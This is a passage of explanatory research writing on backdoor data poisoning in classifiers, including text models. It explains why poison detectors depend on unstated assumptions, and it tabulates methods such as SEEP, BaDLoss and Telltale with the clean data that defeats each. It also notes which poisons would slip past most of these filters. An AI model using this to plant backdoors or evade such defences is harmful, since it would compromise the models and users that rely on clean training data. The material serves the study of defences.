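This trade-off does not always hold. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attack on CIFAR-10 with triggers optimised to slow the learning of the poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked 99.99% of the time. In the two-class calculation, too, a poison with an ordinary loss curve can carry a fully working trigger.

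### Why every detector needs an assumption

Even when an attacker isn't trying to evade detection, a detector cannot tell a backdoor from a natural feature without information about the clean data, as Khaddaj and colleagues pointed out.

Two datasets can be identical in every pixel even though the photographer watermarked some of the horse pictures in one, and an attacker added the same mark to the same pictures in the other. Training on either dataset produces exactly the same losses, forgetting events and confidence scores. Any filter that uses only these records must flag the same pictures in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

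Trusted examples supply some of the missing information. If 1% of the clean data naturally carried the watermark, a random trusted sample of 250 pictures would include two or three watermarked ones on average, and the defender could conclude that the mark is ordinary. The sample would have an 8% chance of including none. If only 0.1% of the clean data carried the watermark, that chance would rise to 78%, and a defender who found none could not tell from the sample whether the mark was natural or a planted trigger.

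A detector therefore has to assume something about how poison differs from clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues find that earlier defences depend on such assumptions, often without stating them. They formalise their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature, and derive from it a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees, which hold only where the assumption does. Targeted clean-label poisons have no trigger, so the assumption doesn't apply to them.

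The methods based on training records make different assumptions, and some clean data satisfies each one.

| Method | What it assumes about poison | Clean data that also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, AUM | The network resists the recorded label | Accidental label errors |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, Harvey | The network learns it before most clean data | Easy, typical examples |
| SEEP | The network becomes almost certain of some poisoned texts, and the rest lie close to them | Groups of very similar, easy texts |
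| ABCS | The network's predictions become confident early | Easy, typical examples |
| BaDLoss | Its loss curve is far from the trusted ones | Examples from rare classes |
| Telltale | Its late losses fall outside the main cluster | Unusual or mislabelled examples |

A poison that the network learns at an ordinary speed, with an ordinary final loss, would violate the first five assumptions. Telltale's assumption might still hold, because the losses of examples that share a trigger could still fluctuate together. A targeted clean-label poison has no shared trigger, so it might violate Telltale's assumption too. Running several filters would force an attacker to violate more than one assumption, but the defender would have to deal with false alarms from all of the filters.
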